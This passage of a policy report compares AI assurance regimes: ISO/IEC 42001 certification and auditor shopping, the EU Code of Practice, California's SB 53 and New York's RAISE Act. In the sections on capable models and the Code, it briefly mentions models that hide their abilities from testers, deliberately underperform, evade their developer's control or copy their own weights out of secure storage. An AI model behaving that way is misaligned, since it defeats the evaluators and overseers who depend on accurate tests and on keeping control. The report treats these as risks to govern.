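| Did you assess the system against them? | A test report with a 1.2% error rate | Conforms |
| Did you choose and justify controls? | A warning label and review by a nurse | Conforms |
| Did a responsible manager accept the remaining risk? | A dated signature | Conforms |

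The company gets its certificate. If hospitals ask the chatbot 20,000 dosing questions a day, it gives about 240 wrong doses, compared with at most 20 under a 0.1% limit. Busy nurses will miss some of these errors.

Nobody in this case lied, so the Gujarat reforms would not have helped. A randomly assigned auditor with a fixed fee would have seen the same documents, and a back-check would probably have confirmed an error rate of about 1.2%. The mistake was the 2% limit, which the standard let the company choose.

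A good auditor might still object to the test. A chatbot with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make six or fewer errors in 500 questions about 13% of the time, so the result does not show with 95% confidence that the company met even its own limit. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a confidence level, and the company could answer that its method was reasonable. A notified body could object to the 2% limit itself, because it would judge the chatbot against the AI Act, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But without a number in the law or a standard, it would have to defend that judgment to a client that could take its next product to another notified body.

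### What a reviewer should ask to see

A hospital, insurer or authority that receives a certificate can find most of these problems by asking for a few documents:

- **The scope of the certificate**, with the names of the systems it covers. The version on sale should match the version in the test report.
- **The risk limits**, with the date on which the company set them and the reasons. A limit dated after the test may simply describe the result.
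- **The full test results**, including failed attempts, the number of questions and where they came from.
- **The list of controls the company left out**, with its reasons.
- **The audit report**, including the faults the auditor found and how many days the audit took. A very short audit of a large company needs an explanation.
- **The certifier's accreditation**, which should cover ISO/IEC 42001 specifically.
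- **Any earlier certifier**, and why the company changed. The company may have had a good reason, such as price, or it may have been about to fail.
- **A release that the company delayed or cancelled because of a bad result.** If it cannot name one after several years, its limits are probably too loose or its tests too easy.

A company may withhold some of this information to protect trade secrets, but the reviewer can offer to read it under a confidentiality agreement. If the company still will not show its risk limits, the certificate is very weak evidence that its product is safe.

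### Choosing a lenient certifier

National accreditation bodies in turn assess whether certifiers are competent and impartial, and ISO/IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42006 partly for this purpose. These bodies recognise one another's work through international agreements, so a certificate issued under one country's accreditation is usually accepted in others.

This lets a company shop around for a certifier. Suppose the accreditation body in country A regularly sends people to watch audits, while the one in country B mostly reads the certifier's paperwork. A certifier accredited in B can skip difficult questions with less risk of being caught, and can charge less because its audits are quicker. A company in A can hire that certifier, and its certificate will cite the same standard as any other. The company can also hire a certifier with no accreditation, since ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary and nothing in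 it forbids this.

Several things limit the practice. Accreditation bodies assess each other, and the rules on audit length in ISO/IEC 42006 make it harder to sell an audit too short to find anything. Such short audits were the obvious sign of trouble in Gujarat. Each EU country has only one national accreditation body, and certifiers normally have to apply to the one in their own country. Under the AI Act, the Commission and other member states can object to a new notified body before it starts work. Large customers can also insist on a certifier they trust.

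Reputation may help a little. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But a buyer who only wants a certificate has no reason to pay extra for a strict auditor, and most auditors in Gujarat still reported what suited their clients.

Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would be more effective. J-PAL reports that Gujarat has done this statewide since 2015, using software that assigns auditors at random so that neither the factory nor the regulator can pick one. The EU could assign notified bodies to providers of biometric AI in the same way, but legislators would probably have to amend the AI Act first, because Article 43 lets the provider choose.

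## Standards for the most capable general-purpose models

A committee can say what counts as a wrong dose for the medical chatbot because the chatbot has one declared job. The general-purpose model underneath it may also write software, explain virology and operate a computer. Many safety researchers worry less about wrong doses than about two larger dangers: a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or it could act against the intent of the people who run it, for example by hiding its abilities from testers. None of the standards described so far sets a limit for either danger, though SC 42's specification on controllability defines what taking back control would mean.

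### Work under way on models and agents

SC 42's projects on generative AI deal mostly with terminology and general guidance. According to ISO/IEC, the committee's members began voting on 30 October 2024 on whether to start TS 25568, which would give guidance on the risks of generative AI. ISO's scope for the draft covers risk sources, the people exposed to them and possible controls, but does not name weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

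Two amendments will add generative AI to the committee's vocabulary and to its framework for machine learning. Both have completed their enquiry ballots. The ballot on the vocabulary amendment ended in November 2025, and the amendment's European edition is due to be published on 17 March 2027 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

Singapore's proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, looks more useful for safety because it covers methods for testing generative AI, including benchmarking and red teaming. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, as SC 42 opened a meeting there with more than 250 experts.

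JTC 21 has no comparable project because the European Commission has not requested one. The ten areas where the Commission has requested standards, listed in its *General FAQ*, all concern high-risk systems. Article 40 of the AI Act would allow a wider request, since it mentions standards for the duties on general-purpose models (European Union, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But the Commission wants to try out a code of practice first, according to *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bertuzzi expects that companies may have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

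NIST and TC260 have named the dangers more plainly, though only in voluntary guidance. NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk. In January 2025, NIST issued a second draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful models. It has continued this work with its agent initiative of February 2026 and its November draft on measuring uplift. TC260 helped produce version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, which covers AI that escapes human control and the misuse of weapons knowledge.

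### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has filled the gap with a code written outside the standards bodies. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and reduce "systemic" risks, which come from the strongest models' capabilities and could spread widely. The Act presumes that these duties apply to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

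The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires every company that follows it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. These include both of the dangers that the formal standards leave out.

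Thirteen independent experts developed the whole Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025). The safety chapter lists nine chairs and vice-chairs, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. They finished in nine months. Companies could press them for changes, but no national body voted on the text.

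The chapter takes a company through four main steps:

1. The company writes a framework that divides each named risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, depend on what a model can do, and include at least one that the company's model has not reached.
2. It evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Testers have to match the skill of realistic attackers in drawing out dangerous abilities, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.
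3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for error. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again before it proceeds with development, release or use.
4. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its reasons, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The report is due by the day of release. The AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 working days for the rest if it believes the company is acting in good faith. A company normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

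The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Breaches with the five-day deadline include a model copying its own weights (the numbers learned in training) out of secure storage.

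Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The Code makes an exception if the model is about as safe as one already accepted, and another if the company cannot find anyone qualified. A public call open for 20 working days can count as an adequate search. If the search fails, the company can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that offered evaluators little time or money might use the second exception often, so the AI Office should ask whom it approached and on what terms.

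### Who sets the limits

Each company sets its own risk tiers. Suppose two developers measure cyber risk with the same 100 hacking tasks. The first sets its dangerous tier at 60 completed tasks and the second at 90. A model that completes 75 would need stronger safeguards at the first company, while the second might release it without them. Both tiers are measurable, as the Code requires. Each company has to justify its choice to the AI Office, which could reject a poor justification, but the Code sets no threshold for the Office to compare with the company's.

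The company also chooses the size of its safety margin. If a model completes 53 of the 100 tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the upper 95% confidence bound on its true success rate is about 61%. A developer that considered only the observed score would place the model below the first company's line of 60, while one that allowed for sampling error could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Better prompts or tools might also raise the score.

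The Code is specific about security threats. It describes outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with no existing access to the company. A security team can plan a mock attack around that description. Requirements for dangerous capabilities were harder to write because researchers do not agree on which test score shows that a model could help someone build a weapon.

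### Who signed the Code

About 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Meta had announced beforehand that it would not, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

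A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in another way. For signatories, the European Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code. This gives a voluntary text considerable force, though less than a harmonised standard would have, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance under its stated objectives.

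Companies also need to know what the Code's general phrases mean. On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code came out, the Commission's publications office released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report explains how to interpret just one of the chapter's ten commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Such guidance can make the Code more exact without amending its text, but it arrives slowly.

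### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

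The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry practice. The law does not specify which standards, and a developer could mention ISO/IEC 42001 without accepting any limit on its model. But the law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a voluntary standard can become binding on a developer that promises to use it. If a developer writes that it will test every model under a particular standard and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

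New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

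| Question | EU Code, Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | California, SB 53 framework | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the verb binding? | Signatories "will" comply; the duties behind the Code are law | Yes, by law | Yes, from January 2027 |
| System or organisation? | Both; the tiers must measure what the model can do | The developer | The developer |
| Who sets the limit? | The company, with reasons | The company | The company |
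| Is there a repeatable test? | Partly; tests must be reproducible, but companies choose them | None prescribed | None prescribed |
| Can an outsider check? | The AI Office gets the report, and outside evaluators normally test the model | Anyone can read the published framework; the state gets incident reports and risk summaries | Anyone can read the published framework; the state office gets incident reports |
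| Does failure stop release? | Yes, if the risk fails the company's own criteria | Only if the framework says so | Only if the framework says so |

The Code does best of the three, mainly because it has a rule on release and gives a regulator the results behind the decision to release. All three let the developer set the limit, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. But under the Code, the developer has to define its limit as a measurable capability and defend it to a public authority, not only to an auditor it pays.

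### The case for formal standards now

Companies' existing frameworks are hard to compare because they use different tiers, with different names and triggers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) sets the Code's measures beside those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all of which issued or revised their frameworks between April and September 2025. A minister could not tell from the five companies' documents whose model came closest to helping an amateur attack a power grid. A standard could require every developer to report the same measurement, even if it did not set a limit.

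A harmonised standard would also offer more legal certainty, because following it creates a presumption of conformity. Under the Code, a developer can follow every measure and still face a dispute over whether its methods were "state of the art". Small developers would gain the most, because they cannot easily pay for such a dispute.

A committee could start from existing work. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of large models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers have so far made limited use of established risk-management methods for their most advanced models, and lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. A committee could use that list as a work programme or as a reason to wait.

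### The case for waiting

Test methods may be out of date before a committee can approve them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, identifies the pace of change as the main challenge for setting standards, because capabilities shift every few months and researchers keep finding new ways to attack models. An ISO project that began in December 2023 could be only now reaching its 36-month deadline, with a test plan written before most developers sold agents.

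An outdated standard could do more harm than no standard if it gave companies legal protection. For example, a cited standard might measure biological risk with a multiple-choice exam. If researchers later discovered that the exam missed a model's ability to guide someone through laboratory work, a company that had used the exam would still keep its presumption of conformity until the Commission restricted or withdrew the citation. The Code avoids this by requiring methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so the duty changes as research advances, but this means a company cannot know exactly what the duty will require next year.

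Open committees would also have difficulty standardizing tests of whether a model can help someone build weapons. A useful test involving pathogens may contain information an attacker would want, and a published test soon ends up in training data. More than 35 countries sent people to SC 42's meeting in Singapore, and some of them would not share such material with one another. A public standard could specify how to build and protect a secret test, but it could hardly include the questions.

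These objections are strong against fixing particular tests and limits in an international standard, but much weaker against standardising how developers report their results. Whatever attack methods are current, a developer can state how many times it ran a test, how often the model succeeded, how much effort the testers made and whether they used a version without safeguards. SC 42 could standardise this reporting now, together with definitions of serious incidents, and leave the tests themselves to a body that can replace them within weeks.

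### Faster routes

NIST's "Zero Drafts" are one attempt to save time. NIST collects comments, writes a preliminary text, and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the initiative as a response to urgent demand from industry. The initiative can shorten drafting, but not the comments and votes that follow.

Government AI institutes could instead publish specifications and update them whenever methods improve. Some already test unreleased models, and they can work with classified information that a standards committee could not see. The Code allows for this, because signatories must take account of risk information from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and similar initiatives if the AI Office endorses them for that purpose.

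Such specifications would also have weaknesses. A text written by a closed group of governments would not count as an international standard in trade law under the *Tuna II* ruling. An institute also depends on the government that funds it, as the White House's dealings with the American centre have shown. Speed alone would not meet the test in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which argues that a credible standard must reduce harm in practice and require evidence good enough to expose shoddy work or attempts to game it.

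Europe could also update the Code. The chairs and vice-chairs of its safety and security chapter called the chapter a possible starting point for global standards, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. The Commission has taken up only part of this. In February 2026 it made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but ranked codes of practice lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

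The most promising arrangement divides the work by how quickly each part changes. Institutes would write and revise the tests, regulators would decide which results should stop a release, and SC 42 would standardise the reporting format once several countries had used it. American developers could adopt the tests without waiting for Congress. If they named the test specification in the frameworks they publish under SB 53, California could enforce their compliance with it.
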